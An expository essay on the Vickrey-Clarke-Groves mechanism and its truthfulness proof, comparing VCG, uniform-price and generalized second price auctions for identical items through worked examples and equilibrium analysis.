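# The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism and the Generalized Second Price Auction for Identical Items

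## How the mechanism works and what it assumes

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, is a method for making a joint decision when only the participants know what each possible outcome is worth to them. Whoever runs it asks the participants to report their values, picks the outcome with the greatest total reported value, and charges each participant the loss that their presence causes the others. Auctions are the usual setting, but a town could use the same method to decide whether to build a bridge. The mechanism is named after three economists who published parts of the idea between 1961 and 1973.

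Sellers with several items often use simpler rules than VCG. In a uniform-price auction of identical items, every winner pays the same price per item, such as the highest losing bid. In the generalized second price auction, or GSP, which search companies have used to sell advertising slots, the seller ranks the bidders by bid and charges each winner the bid of the bidder ranked just below. With a single item for sale, the top bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid under all three rules. With more items, the results can differ, and the size of the difference depends on what the buyers want and how they bid.

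### Values, money and honesty

VCG assumes that participants have *private values*, meaning that each participant knows what an outcome is worth to them in money, and nothing anyone else knows would change that figure. A collector who wants a painting for her own wall has a private value. A company bidding for an oil field does not, because a rival's drilling results could change its estimate of how much oil is there.

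The other assumption is *quasilinear utility*, which means that a participant $i$ who values outcome $a$ at $v_i(a)$ and pays $p_i$ gains $v_i(a)-p_i$. Money therefore counts the same at every level of wealth. The collector who values her painting at 10 and gets it for 6 gains 4. If an inheritance would raise the most she is willing to pay from 10 to 15, her utility is not quasilinear, and the painting has no single value to her. The assumption is probably harmless for small purchases and less safe for a house.

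The mechanism relies on payments. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, contrasts it with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns voting without payments. Under that theorem, if there are at least three candidates and any of them could win, the only voting rule that no voter can ever manipulate is one that lets a single voter decide. Payments can avoid this limitation because the organiser can charge each participant for their influence on the result.

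An allocation is *efficient* when it has the greatest total value to the participants, not counting payments. If three bidders value a painting at 10, 8 and 5, efficiency requires that the first bidder get it, whatever she pays, because her payment only moves money from her to the seller.

A mechanism is *truthful* when reporting one's true value is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other report, whatever the others report. Two obvious ways of selling the painting are not truthful. If the seller gives it free to whoever reports the highest value, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. If the winner pays her own bid, the collector who bids her true value of 10 and wins gains nothing. She would do better to bid just above 8 if she knew that 8 was the highest other bid.

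She doesn't know it, so she has to guess, and her best guess depends on how her rivals are guessing. The usual tool for such problems is *Nash equilibrium*, a set of bids where no bidder gains by changing only their own. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* works out an equilibrium for auctions where the winner pays their own bid and each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With two bidders, each bids half their value. If the rival does this, a bid of $b$ (up to one half) wins with probability $2b$, so a bidder with value $v$ gains $2b(v-b)$ on average, which is greatest at $b=v/2$. With $N$ bidders, each bids $(N-1)/N$ of their value, so ten bidders each bid nine tenths.

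Each of those bids is the best one only if the rivals bid by the same rule and the bidder is right about how the rivals' values are distributed. Truthfulness is a stronger condition. It requires that bidding one's true value be best whatever the rivals bid, so a bidder doesn't need to predict their bids.

### From reports to payments

VCG runs in four steps.

1. Every participant reports a value for each possible outcome.
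2. The auctioneer adds up the reported values for each outcome and chooses the outcome with the greatest total.
3. For each participant in turn, the auctioneer sets that person's report aside and finds the greatest total that the others could have had.
4. The participant pays that figure minus the others' total at the outcome actually chosen.

Economists call the amount in the last step the participant's externality, and a payment equal to it a *pivot payment*, because only a participant whose report changes the decision (a pivotal one) ever pays anything. Write $\hat v_j$ for the values that participant $j$ reports, which may or may not be the true ones, and $a$ for the chosen outcome. Then participant $i$ pays

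$$p_i=\max_{x}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x)\;-\;\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a),$$

where $x$ runs over all the possible outcomes. The first sum is what the others could have had without $i$, and the second is what they do have.

For the painting, the possible outcomes are the possible winners. With bids of 10, 8 and 5, the first bidder wins, and the payments are as follows.

| Bid | Others' best total without this bidder | Others' total at the chosen outcome | Payment |
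|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The winner pays the second-highest bid and the losers pay nothing, so this is a *second-price auction*. *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Brown University, also describes the winner's payment as her bid minus a rebate equal to the value she adds. Her participation raises the greatest possible total value from 8 to 10, so she receives a rebate of 2 on her bid of 10 and pays 8.

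Vickrey designed this auction as a sealed-bid version of the ordinary ascending auction. In an ascending auction, bidding stops at about the second-highest value, when only one bidder is left. A seller can get the same result in a single round by collecting sealed bids, awarding the item to the highest bidder and charging the second-highest bid.

Bidders should bid their full value because a bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. Suppose the painting is worth 10 to her. If the highest rival bid is 8, any bid above 8 wins at a price of 8, and any bid below 8 forgoes a gain of 2. If the highest rival bid is 12, she can win only by bidding more than 12, and she would then pay 12 for something worth 10 to her. A bid of 10 is right in both cases, so she doesn't need to know which one she is in. Vickrey saw this as a practical advantage, because bidders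 can concentrate on what the item is worth to them instead of spending effort on assessing the market.

Vickrey also considered charging the winner the third-highest bid, but rejected the idea. Under that rule, bidders can have a reason to bid above their values. If rivals bid 12 and 5, our collector, who values the painting at 10, could bid 13, win, and pay only 5. But if they bid 12 and 11, the same bid would win at a price of 11, and she would lose 1. Her best bid depends on her rivals' bids, which she has to guess, so the painting may go to someone who doesn't value it most.

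The second-price rule requires bidders to trust the seller. A dishonest seller who has seen the top bid of 10 could add a fake bid of 9.90 and charge the winner that amount. To guard against this, Vickrey suggested having a trustworthy third party hold the bids and deliver them all at once, and showing the winner the bid that set the price. He also worried that an agent selling on someone else's behalf could join with the top bidder to buy off the second-highest bidder, which would lower the price to the third-highest bid.

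### Why a false report cannot help

The argument for one painting goes case by case. The general argument is shorter, and it covers a wider class of payments. A *Groves payment* has the form

$$p_i=h_i(\hat v_{-i})\;-\;\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a),$$

where $\hat v_{-i}$ stands for the reports of everyone except $i$, and $h_i$ can be any function of those reports. In words, the participant pays an amount that their own report cannot change, minus the others' total reported value at the chosen outcome. The pivot payment is the Groves payment for which $h_i$ equals the others' best total without $i$.

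Fix a participant $i$ with true values $v_i$, and fix the others' reports, honest or not. If $i$'s report leads the auctioneer to choose outcome $a$, then $i$ gains

$$v_i(a)-p_i \;=\; \Big[v_i(a)+\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a)\Big]-h_i(\hat v_{-i}).$$

The bracket is the total value of the outcome, counting $i$'s true value and everyone else's reported values. $i$'s report cannot change the last term, so $i$'s best report is one that leads the auctioneer to choose the outcome that maximizes the bracket.

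An honest report does that. When $i$ reports $v_i$, the total that the auctioneer maximises is the bracket itself. Call the resulting outcome $a$, and let $a'$ be the outcome that follows from some false report. Since $a$ has the greatest total of all the possible outcomes,

$$v_i(a)+\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a)\;\ge\; v_i(a')+\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a').$$

Subtracting $h_i(\hat v_{-i})$ from both sides leaves $i$'s gain on each side, so $i$ gains at least as much by reporting honestly, which completes the proof. If everyone reports honestly, the reported totals are the true ones and the outcome is efficient.

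The painting example illustrates the proof. For the collector, $h_i$ is 8. When she wins, the bracket is 10 and she gains 2. If she bids 7, the painting goes to the bidder who values it at 8, the bracket falls to 8 and her gain falls to 0. For that bidder, $h_i$ is 10. If he bids 11, he wins, but the bracket is 8 because it contains his true value, not his bid, so he ends up 2 worse off than if he had stayed out.

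The proof relies on quasilinear utility to add a payment to a value and get a gain. It also relies on private values, because otherwise $v_i$ could depend on what the others know and would no longer be simple to report. Finally, it requires the auctioneer to find the outcome with the greatest total value, which is trivial for one painting but can be very hard when many different items are for sale.

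The proof shows that honesty is never worse than the alternatives, though other bids can do equally well. Against a highest rival bid of 8, the collector gets the same result by bidding 9, 10 or 1,000. The proof also covers only one participant acting at a time, so it doesn't rule out gains from collusion. If the bidders at 10 and 8 agree that the bidder at 8 will stay away, the price drops to 5 and they can share the 3 they have saved. Vickrey explicitly assumed that bidders would not collude when he recommended the second-price auction.

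Honest bids form a Nash equilibrium in the second-price auction, since no one can gain by changing theirs, but there are other equilibria. If the bidder who values the painting at 8 bids 12 and the other two bid 0, he wins and pays 0. The collector could win only by bidding more than 12 and paying 12, so she cannot gain by changing her bid, and neither can anyone else. These bids therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though the painting goes to a bidder who doesn't value it most.

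This equilibrium is not very believable, because the collector loses nothing by bidding 10 instead of 0 and does better with 10 if the bid of 12 fails to appear. Still, a Nash equilibrium alone is a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy, and in an auction without dominant strategies one has to argue for a particular equilibrium.

### How large the payments can be

Because the proof works for every choice of $h_i$, truthfulness alone does not determine the size of the payments. The simplest choice is to set $h_i$ to zero, so each participant receives the others' total. In the sale of the painting, the winner would then pay nothing and each of the two losers would receive 10. The bidders would still have an incentive to be honest, but the seller would give away the painting and pay out 20.

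Pivot payments avoid this. Nisan shows that if no reported value is negative, each payment is between zero and the payer's reported value. This condition holds in an ordinary sale, where nobody has to take an item they dislike.

For the upper limit, let $a$ be the chosen outcome and $x$ the outcome that would be best for the others without $i$. The auctioneer chose $a$ over $x$, so everyone's total at $a$ is at least everyone's total at $x$. The total at $x$ consists of the others' best total plus $i$'s reported value for $x$, and that reported value is zero or more. Hence

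$$\hat v_i(a)+\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(a)\;\ge\;\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x).$$

Subtracting the others' total at $a$ from both sides leaves $i$'s reported value on the left and $i$'s pivot payment on the right. A participant who reports honestly therefore never pays more than the outcome is worth to them.

The lower limit holds because the outcome $a$ is among the outcomes that the others could have had without $i$. Their best total without $i$ is therefore at least their total at $a$, so the difference between the two is never negative.

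That last step assumes a sale, where every item is still available to the other buyers if one leaves. If a seller leaves, the seller's goods go too, and the others may be worse off. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* that, in general, participants pay if their presence makes the others worse off and receive money if it makes them better off.

Suppose a seller values an item at 4 and a buyer values it at 10. The buyer pays 4, because the seller would have kept an item worth that much if the buyer were absent, and the seller receives 10, the value the buyer would have missed out on without the seller. The trade is efficient and both sides have reason to report their values honestly, but the payments leave a deficit of 6 that someone must cover.

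### What Vickrey, Clarke and Groves each contributed

In 1961 Vickrey imagined a public agency that buys a commodity from a few large suppliers and sells it to a few large purchasers, all of whom would normally misreport their supply or demand to move the price. In his scheme, a supplier receives, for the $r$th unit delivered, the price that would have cleared the market if that supplier had held back everything beyond $r$ units. Purchasers pay according to a symmetric rule. Nobody gains directly from a misreport, but the agency pays out more than it takes in, and Vickrey doubted that the scheme could be worth its cost. He was more hopeful about sales of indivisible items in fixed supply, the setting of the second-price auction.

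Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, derived the same kind of payment for a different problem. A public good, such as a park, serves everyone at once, so people have a reason to understate what it is worth to them and let others pay. Clarke first assigns each person a share of the cost, with the shares together covering the cost of supply. Each person then pays a fixed charge, which depends on their share and on what the others report. They also pay a variable charge, or receive a rebate, for how far their own report moves the output from what it would have been if they had accepted their share. Clarke assumed there were no income effects, which is the same as the quasilinear assumption.

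A yes-or-no decision about a library shows what the cost shares do. The library costs 90, and three residents value it at 40, 40 and 25, a total of 105, so the town should build it. Nisan fits such a project into the mechanism by treating the cost as the value of an extra participant, the government. Without the first resident, the other values total 65, which is 25 less than the cost, so that resident is pivotal and pays 25. The second resident also pays 25, and the third pays 10. The town collects 60, which leaves 30 of the cost uncovered.

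Clarke's scheme with equal shares of 30 compares the town's decision with the one it would have made if a given resident had merely accepted a share of 30. The town would still have built the library in each case, so no resident's report changes the decision and each pays 30. These payments cover the cost, but the third resident pays 30 for a library worth only 25 to them. Both sets of payments are Groves payments, and both give every resident a reason to be honest. They differ only in the term that does not depend on the resident's own report.

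In Clarke's scheme, the contributions always cover the cost and can exceed it. Under simplifying assumptions about demand, he estimated that the excess is 0.05 percent of the cost when there are eleven participants and a ten percent gap between each person's assigned price and the price implied by the others' reports.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a conglomerate whose head uses division managers' reports to make a decision that affects every division, such as how to divide a scarce resource. A manager who cares only about their own division may do better by lying. Groves's solution was for the head to take each division's own profit, add the profit the head expects all the other divisions to make given the reports, and subtract a constant, which Groves likened to a franchise fee. He was not writing about auctions or public goods, and he cited neither Vickrey nor Clarke.

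Groves compared his scheme with ordinary profit sharing, which also aligns managers' interests with the firm's but lets one manager's bad decision lower everybody's pay. Under his scheme, a manager's pay still depends on what the other managers report, but not on how well they then run their divisions. His theorem was weaker than the one proved above. It showed that honest reporting is best for each manager provided that the others also report honestly and decide well, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. His lasting contribution is the general form of the payment, which combines the others' total with a free term. Under certain conditions on the values participants might have, only payments of this form make an efficient mechanism truthful.

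According to *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Vickrey's design was neglected for a decade before later economists combined it with the work of Clarke and Groves into a mechanism that also handles different items and packages of them. Ausubel and Milgrom note in that paper that the mechanism goes by various names, and sources differ on what "VCG" covers. Nisan uses it for every mechanism with an efficient choice and Groves payments. Jackson and colleagues call that whole family the Groves mechanisms and keep "VCG", or "pivotal", for the one member that uses pivot payments. The Brown University notes make the same distinction.

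The narrower use of "VCG" is safer. It refers to the mechanism that chooses the efficient outcome based on the reported values and charges pivot payments, while a "Groves payment" is any payment of the general form. Every Groves mechanism is truthful, but some require the seller to pay the losers.

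## Identical items, one to a buyer: three price rules compared

A seller has two identical prints of a photograph and three interested buyers. Ada values a print at 10, Ben at 8 and Cleo at 5, and none of them has any use for a second one (*single-unit demand*). The efficient allocation gives the prints to Ada and Ben, for a total value of 18. VCG, the uniform-price auction and GSP all produce this allocation if the buyers bid their values, but they do not all charge the same prices.

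### The VCG price

Suppose the buyers report honestly. Without Ada, Ben and Cleo would get the prints, for a total value of 13. With Ada, Ben gets 8 and Cleo gets nothing, so Ada pays $13-8=5$. Without Ben, Ada and Cleo would get a total of 15, and with him Ada gets 10, so Ben also pays 5. Cleo pays nothing because Ada and Ben get a total of 18 with or without her.

Ada and Ben pay the same price, although they value the prints differently, because each displaces Cleo. Ben gets a print whether or not Ada takes part, but without her, Cleo would get the other one, which is worth 5 to her. Ben's presence has the same effect on Cleo.

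The same holds for any number of items. Let there be $k$ identical items and $n$ buyers, with $n>k$, and write the bids in order as $b_1\ge b_2\ge\dots\ge b_n$. The $k$ highest bidders win. If the winner ranked $i$ had stayed away, the other $k-1$ winners would have kept their items and the bidder ranked $k+1$ would have received the spare one. The pivot payment is therefore

$$p_i=\Big(\sum_{j\le k,\,j\ne i} b_j+b_{k+1}\Big)-\sum_{j\le k,\,j\ne i} b_j=b_{k+1}.$$

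Under VCG, every winner pays the highest losing bid. If there are at least as many items as buyers, no winner displaces another buyer, so the items are free. The derivation does not assume that bids are honest, so VCG and the uniform-price auction at the highest losing bid charge the same amounts for every possible set of bids. They are the same auction, so the uniform-price auction is truthful because VCG is.

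As with the single painting, a buyer's bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. Ada and Ben each face a price of 5, while Cleo, whose rivals bid 10 and 8, would have to pay 8 to win. In effect, each buyer gets a take-it-or-leave-it offer at a price set by their rivals' bids, and a buyer who bids honestly accepts it exactly when it is worth accepting.

Shah, in *Algorithmic Game Theory & Mechanism Design*, derives the same price from a more general auction of advertising slots. A VCG payment in that auction is a sum of terms, one for each step down the page. Each term is a lower bidder's value per click multiplied by the clicks that bidder loses by being one slot lower. If every slot draws the same number of clicks, a bidder loses none by moving down a slot, so every term is zero except the one for the bidder who gets no slot. Every winner therefore pays that bidder's value per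 click.

Two results proved in Roughgarden (2014), *Unit-Demand Bidders and Walrasian Equilibria*, give other ways to understand the price of 5. Both apply to a wider setting in which the items may differ and each buyer wants only one. First, a VCG price equals the extra value that a duplicate of the item would create. Here, a third print would go to Cleo and add 5 to the total value. Second, VCG prices are the lowest *market-clearing prices*, at which every buyer gets the purchase they like best and any unsold item has a price of zero. Any common price between 5 and 8 clears the market for the two prints, since all three buyers want a print below 5 and only Ada wants one above 8. In Roughgarden's example of a single item with values of 10, 8, 4 and 3, the clearing prices run from 8 to 10 and the second-price auction charges 8.

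### The first rejected bid and the last accepted bid

In 1961, Vickrey used an ascending auction to arrive at the rule that winners pay the highest losing bid. The seller offers all $m$ items at once, and bidders may raise their bids even when the new bid is not the highest. Bidding stops at about the $(m+1)$th highest value, when nobody wants to go further. In the prints example, Cleo drops out at a price of 5, and the two remaining buyers each get a print and each pay 5.

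Vickrey added the condition that the items be "actually identical". Suppose the prints carry edition numbers and Ada would pay more for number 1 than for number 2. Then the seller has to decide who gets first choice, and a single price no longer works for both prints. He thought small differences in quality partly explained why sellers more often auctioned similar items one after another.

Selling the prints one after another brings back the guesswork that the second-price auction removes. In the last sale each remaining buyer can bid up to their value, but in the first a buyer has to consider whether the next print might sell for less. Vickrey solved the case of two items and $N$ buyers whose values are uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum, with the first item sold in a sealed-bid second-price auction. In equilibrium each buyer bids $(N-2)/(N-1)$ of their value for the first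 item. With three buyers that is one half, so Ada, Ben and Cleo would bid 5, 4 and 2.50 for the first print, and Ada would get it for 4. Ben would then get the second print for 5, because Cleo would bid up to her value.

In this example the sequential sale earns the seller 9, compared with 10 from selling both prints at once. But the two methods earn the same amount on average across all the values the buyers might have had. With $N$ buyers, each item sells for an average of $(N-2)/(N+1)$ of the maximum possible value, or a quarter with three buyers. But Vickrey expected the sequential sale to misallocate items when buyers differ in ways their rivals know about, though he found even the simplest such case too complicated to analyze fully.

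Vickrey then turned to sealed bids for many identical items, such as an issue of bonds. The usual practice was to accept the highest bids and charge each winner their own bid. An alternative was to charge every winner the last accepted bid, which is the lowest winning bid. People generally defended this alternative as fair because it charges everyone the same price. Vickrey thought its more important advantage was that buyers bid closer to their values, since a buyer's own bid is less likely to affect the price.

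He argued that to get all of that advantage, the seller has to charge the first rejected bid instead of the last accepted one. The difference matters a good deal with two prints, though it may be trivial with thousands of bonds and small buyers. If the buyers bid 10, 8 and 5, the last accepted bid is Ben's 8, so both winners pay 8 and Ben gains nothing. If Ben bids 6 instead, he still wins, both winners pay 6, and he gains 2. Ada could also cut her price from 8 to 6 by bidding 6 while Ben bids 8, because she would then be the lowest winner. The lowest winner's own bid sets the price they pay, and any buyer might turn out to be the lowest winner.

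How far buyers would shade their bids depends on what they expect of their rivals. Under the same assumption as before, the three buyers' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a known maximum. A buyer's bid sets the price only when one rival has bid more and the other has bid less. The higher rival is then certain to get a print and doesn't affect the buyer's choice of bid, so the buyer competes with the lower rival for the other print at a price equal to the buyer's own bid. This is the same as a two-bidder auction in which the winner pays their own bid, so the equilibrium is again to bid half one's value. Ada, Ben and Cleo would bid 5, 4 and 2.50, and both winners would pay 4.

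The seller therefore gets 4 per print under the last-accepted-bid rule, but would have gotten 5 under the first-rejected-bid rule. If Cleo had valued a print at 1, the prices would have been 4 and 1. On average, the two rules yield the same price. The second-highest of three such values averages half the maximum, and buyers bid half their value under the last-accepted-bid rule, so the price averages a quarter of the maximum. The third-highest value also averages a quarter of the maximum, and buyers bid their full value under the first-rejected-bid rule. This agrees with Vickrey's claim that the first-rejected-bid rule, which looks needlessly generous to buyers, should in the long run yield as high an average price as the rule he called "greedier".

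His second condition was that each bidder wants at most one unit. A buyer who wants two may hold back the bid for the second, because that bid could set the price of the first. He also assumed no collusion and a fixed number of items.

Like the second-price auction, the first-rejected-bid rule has Nash equilibria besides the honest one, and in some of them the seller earns nothing. Suppose Ada bids 10, Ben bids 8 and Cleo bids 0. The price is zero. Cleo could win only by bidding more than 8, and would then pay 8 for a print worth 5 to her, so she has no reason to change her bid, and neither do the others. Burkett and Woodward (2020), in *Uniform-Price Auctions with a Last Accepted Bid Pricing Rule*, mention such zero-revenue equilibria as a reason to consider the last accepted bid, because the auction they analyse under that rule has a unique equilibrium. How much this matters depends on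 how likely Cleo is to bid 0, even though an honest bid could never leave her worse off. With three attentive buyers the danger seems small. It is larger if bidding takes effort, because a buyer who expects to lose might not bother.

### What GSP charges for identical items

GSP extends the second-price auction differently, by charging each winner the next bid below their own. *CSC304 Lecture 8*, a set of teaching slides on auctions, includes a question for students about whether this rule or the highest-losing-bid rule makes truthful bidding the best strategy in a sale of two identical games consoles.

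Under GSP, bidding one's true value is not the best strategy. The table shows the payments for the prints if everyone bids their value, and includes the last-accepted-bid rule for comparison.

| Price rule | Ada pays | Ben pays | Seller receives | Example of a better bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest losing bid (VCG) | 5 | 5 | 10 | None |
| Next bid down (GSP) | 8 | 5 | 13 | Ada bids 6 and pays 5 |
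| Lowest winning bid | 8 | 8 | 16 | Ben bids 6 and pays 6 |

Under GSP, Ada pays 3 more than Ben for an identical print. If she lowers her bid to 6, she drops to second place behind Ben and pays Cleo's bid of 5, which raises her gain from 2 to 5. She loses nothing by ranking second, because the prints are identical.

GSP is not truthful, even though Ada pays somebody else's bid, as the winner does in a second-price auction. Her own bid determines her rank, and her rank determines whose bid she pays. A second-price auction has only one winning rank, so the winner cannot move to a cheaper one.

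Suppose there are two prints and only Ada and Ben bid. VCG charges neither of them, because there is a print for each. GSP charges Ada 8 and Ben nothing. If Ada bid 1 instead, Ben would take first place and she would get her print for nothing.

Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz prove in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* that for any given set of bids, no winner pays less under GSP than under VCG. The 13 against 10 in the table is an example. They also show that bidding honestly under GSP can reduce a bidder's gain, even when the items are almost identical. In their example, two advertising slots receive 200 and 199 clicks an hour, and three advertisers value a click at \$10, \$4 and \$2. If all three bid their values, the first advertiser gets the better slot at \$4 a click and gains \$1,200 an hour. If she bid \$3 instead, she would get the other slot, with one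 fewer click an hour, at \$2 a click and gain \$1,592.

### Why the winners pay one price in equilibrium

After Ada lowers her bid to 6, Ben is in first place and pays 6 instead of 5. If he lowers his own bid to 5.50, he drops to second place and pays 5 again, while Ada returns to first place and pays 5.50. She can then lower her bid to 5.20, and so on. At each step, the buyer in first place has a reason to bid just below the other winner, so the bids fall towards Cleo's.

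This suggests that the only resting point is one at which both winners pay the same price, and that turns out to be true in general. Take $k\ge 2$ identical items and more than $k$ buyers. Suppose the bids $b_1\ge b_2\ge\dots\ge b_n$ form a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which each buyer makes a definite bid and doesn't choose at random. The bidder in first place pays $b_2$, the next pays $b_3$, and the last winner pays $b_{k+1}$. The claim is that

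$$b_2=b_3=\dots=b_{k+1}.$$

Suppose, for contradiction, that $b_2>b_{k+1}$. Let $b_j$ be the lowest bid above $b_{k+1}$, so $2\le j\le k$. If the first-place bidder lowers her bid to an amount strictly between $b_{k+1}$ and $b_j$, the bidders at ranks 2 to $j$ each move up one place and she takes rank $j$, which still wins. The next bid below hers is $b_{k+1}$, so she gets the same item but pays $b_{k+1}$ instead of $b_2$. She gains, so the bids were not an equilibrium.

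All the winners therefore pay the same price, $p$. To find how high $p$ can be, we write the buyers' values in order as $v_1\ge v_2\ge\dots\ge v_n$.

No winner can value the item at less than $p$, because such a winner would do better by bidding zero and losing. So at least $k$ buyers have values of $p$ or more, and therefore $p\le v_k$.

No loser can value the item at more than $p$, because a loser who did could profit by bidding slightly above $p$. The next-highest bid would then be $p$, so that buyer would win an item and pay $p$. Therefore at most $k$ buyers have values above $p$, so $p\ge v_{k+1}$.

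Putting these together gives

$$v_{k+1}\;\le\;p\;\le\;v_k.$$

For the prints, the price lies between 5 and 8. The market-clearing prices span the same range for much the same reason, since at a clearing price no winner regrets buying and no loser wishes to buy. It also follows that the items go to the buyers who value them most, so every pure Nash equilibrium under GSP with two or more identical items is efficient.

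That last fact is a little surprising, because it doesn't hold for the truthful auction. Suppose Ben and Cleo each bid 12 for a print and Ada bids 0. Under the highest-losing-bid rule the price is zero, but Ada would have to pay 12 to win a print, so the bids form an equilibrium in which she wins nothing despite having the highest value. GSP has no such equilibrium. The buyers in first and second place would have to pay the same price, so the second-ranked bid would have to equal Ada's bid. She could then take second place by bidding slightly more, without having to outbid the buyer in first place.

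With one item this protection disappears, because the second-highest bidder wins nothing. Edelman and colleagues therefore add a restriction on equilibria, which for a single item requires the loser to bid at least their own value. With two or more identical items, ordinary Nash equilibrium is enough for efficiency.

This is not a clear advantage of GSP over VCG, however, because buyers who bid their values under VCG never reach its bad equilibrium. They have no such simple policy under GSP, where the efficient result depends on their finding an equilibrium.

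### When the price equals the VCG price

The VCG price, $v_{k+1}$, is at the bottom of the range. GSP can also have equilibria with higher prices. Suppose Ada bids 10 while Ben and Cleo both bid 7, and the tie goes to Ben. Ada and Ben each pay 7. Either of them would lose their print by bidding less than 7, and Cleo could win only by paying 7 for something worth 5 to her. So nobody gains by changing their bid, and the seller receives 14, compared with 10 under VCG.

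The price is above 5 only because Cleo, who loses, bids more than a print is worth to her. She gains nothing by this and takes a risk, because if Ben lowered his bid to 6, she would have to buy a print for 6. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012), in *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions*, show that under GSP a bid above one's value is never better than a bid equal to it. If the next bid down is above one's value, the higher bid wins at a loss. If the next bid down is at or below one's value, bidding one's value would have won the same place at the same price. They therefore assume that bidders never bid above value.

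With that assumption, the equilibrium price must be the VCG price. The highest loser bids $b_{k+1}=p$, and the $k$ winners bid at least $p$. If nobody bids above value, all $k+1$ of these buyers have values of at least $p$, so $v_{k+1}\ge p$. Since $p$ is also at least $v_{k+1}$, the two are equal. For the prints, the price is 5.

The assumption is reasonable but open to question. A losing advertiser might bid above its value to raise what a competitor pays, which costs the loser nothing as long as the winners' bids don't change.

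### How ties have to fall

In equilibrium, every winning bid except the highest equals the highest losing bid. This is awkward because the outcome then depends on how the auction breaks ties. In the equilibrium at the VCG price, Ada bids 10 and Ben and Cleo both bid 5, which requires that Ben win the tie for the print.

If ties go to the buyer with the higher value, an equilibrium always exists. In one equilibrium, the buyer with the highest value bids that value, the buyers with the next $k$ values all bid $v_{k+1}$, and everyone else bids their value. The $k$ buyers with the highest values win and each pay $v_{k+1}$. A winner who bids less than $v_{k+1}$ loses the item, and a loser who bids enough to win pays at least $v_{k+1}$, which is no less than the item is worth to them.

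No seller could apply such a rule, because the seller doesn't know the values. Edelman and colleagues instead order tied bidders at random in their model, which leaves no pure Nash equilibrium for the prints. In an equilibrium, the second- and third-highest bids would still have to be equal, so each of those two bidders would sometimes win at the price $p$ and sometimes lose. A bidder who valued a print at more than $p$ would bid slightly more to win for certain, and one who valued it at less would rather lose. Both would therefore have to value a print at exactly $p$, but no two of our three buyers have the same value.

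The trouble comes mostly from allowing any number as a bid. Ben wants to bid as little above 5 as possible, but there is no smallest number above 5. Real auctions have a minimum increment, and Edelman and colleagues note that search engines accepted bids only in one-cent steps. If Ada and Ben both bid 5.01 and Cleo bids 5.00, with ties broken at random, one winner pays 5.01 and the other pays 5.00. Raising a winning bid would mean paying 5.01 for certain, and lowering it to 5.00 would risk losing the print to Cleo, so these bids are an equilibrium. The rule that ties go to the higher value is best understood as shorthand for this extra cent.

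Overture, an early seller of search advertising, ranked equal bids in the order advertisers placed them. Under that rule, Ben could keep his print with a bid of 5 if he placed it before Cleo placed hers.

### A footnote about equal clickthrough rates

Advertising slots are sometimes approximately identical items. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, remark that when a web page shows its ads in a horizontal row, the clickthrough rate (how often users click on an ad) doesn't vary much by position. In a footnote they add that if all $S$ slots have the same clickthrough rate, VCG and GSP "both reduce" to an auction that charges the bid of advertiser $S+1$.

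This is wrong for GSP as a description of how the two auctions turn bids into payments. With two slots and bids of 10, 8 and 5, advertiser $S+1$ bids 5. VCG charges each winner 5. GSP charges the top bidder 8 and the second bidder 5, because its rules are the same whether or not the slots are equally good. Shah makes the same point in passing, listing GSP for two identical slots as an auction in which honesty is not a dominant strategy.

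As a statement about equilibrium prices, the footnote is right, and one can read this off from the paper's own inequalities. Varian and Harris write $x_s$ for the clicks that slot $s$ receives, $v_s$ for the value of a click to the advertiser who holds it, and $p_s$ for the price per click. In equilibrium, they require that

$$v_s(x_s-x_{s+1})+p_{s+1}x_{s+1}\;\ge\;p_sx_s\;\ge\;v_{s+1}(x_s-x_{s+1})+p_{s+1}x_{s+1}.$$

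If neighbouring slots have equal clicks, $x_s-x_{s+1}$ is zero and both ends of the inequality become $p_{s+1}x_s$, so $p_s=p_{s+1}$ and all the slots have the same price. The position below the last slot gets zero clicks, so the inequality for the last slot becomes $v_S\ge p_S\ge v_{S+1}$, which is the range found above. With three slots of $x$ clicks each, the seller's revenue lies between $3v_4x$ and $3v_3x$, and only the lower bound is the VCG revenue.

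Even on this reading, the footnote needs a qualification. Both auctions charge the bid of advertiser $S+1$ in equilibrium, but that bid need not be the same in each. An advertiser has good reason to bid their value under VCG, whereas under GSP advertiser $S+1$ could bid as high as $v_S$ unless one assumes that nobody bids above value. The distinction matters to anyone who sets up a GSP auction for equally good slots and tells advertisers to bid what a click is worth to them, because the advertiser with the highest value will overpay by following that advice.

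### When buyers do not know each other's values

All the equilibrium results so far assume that buyers can respond to each other's actual bids. Ada can bid just below Ben only if she knows roughly what Ben and Cleo are bidding. That may be realistic for advertisers who compete for the same keyword every day, but not for three people at a single sale.

Gomes and Sweeney (2014), in *Bayes–Nash equilibria of the generalized second-price auction*, study GSP when each bidder knows their own value but only the probability distribution of the others' values. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each bidder's rule for choosing a bid does best on average against the rules the others follow. They find that with two positions, an efficient equilibrium exists only if the second position receives sufficiently fewer clicks than the first. Identical items correspond to positions with equal clicks, which is the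 case furthest from meeting this condition.

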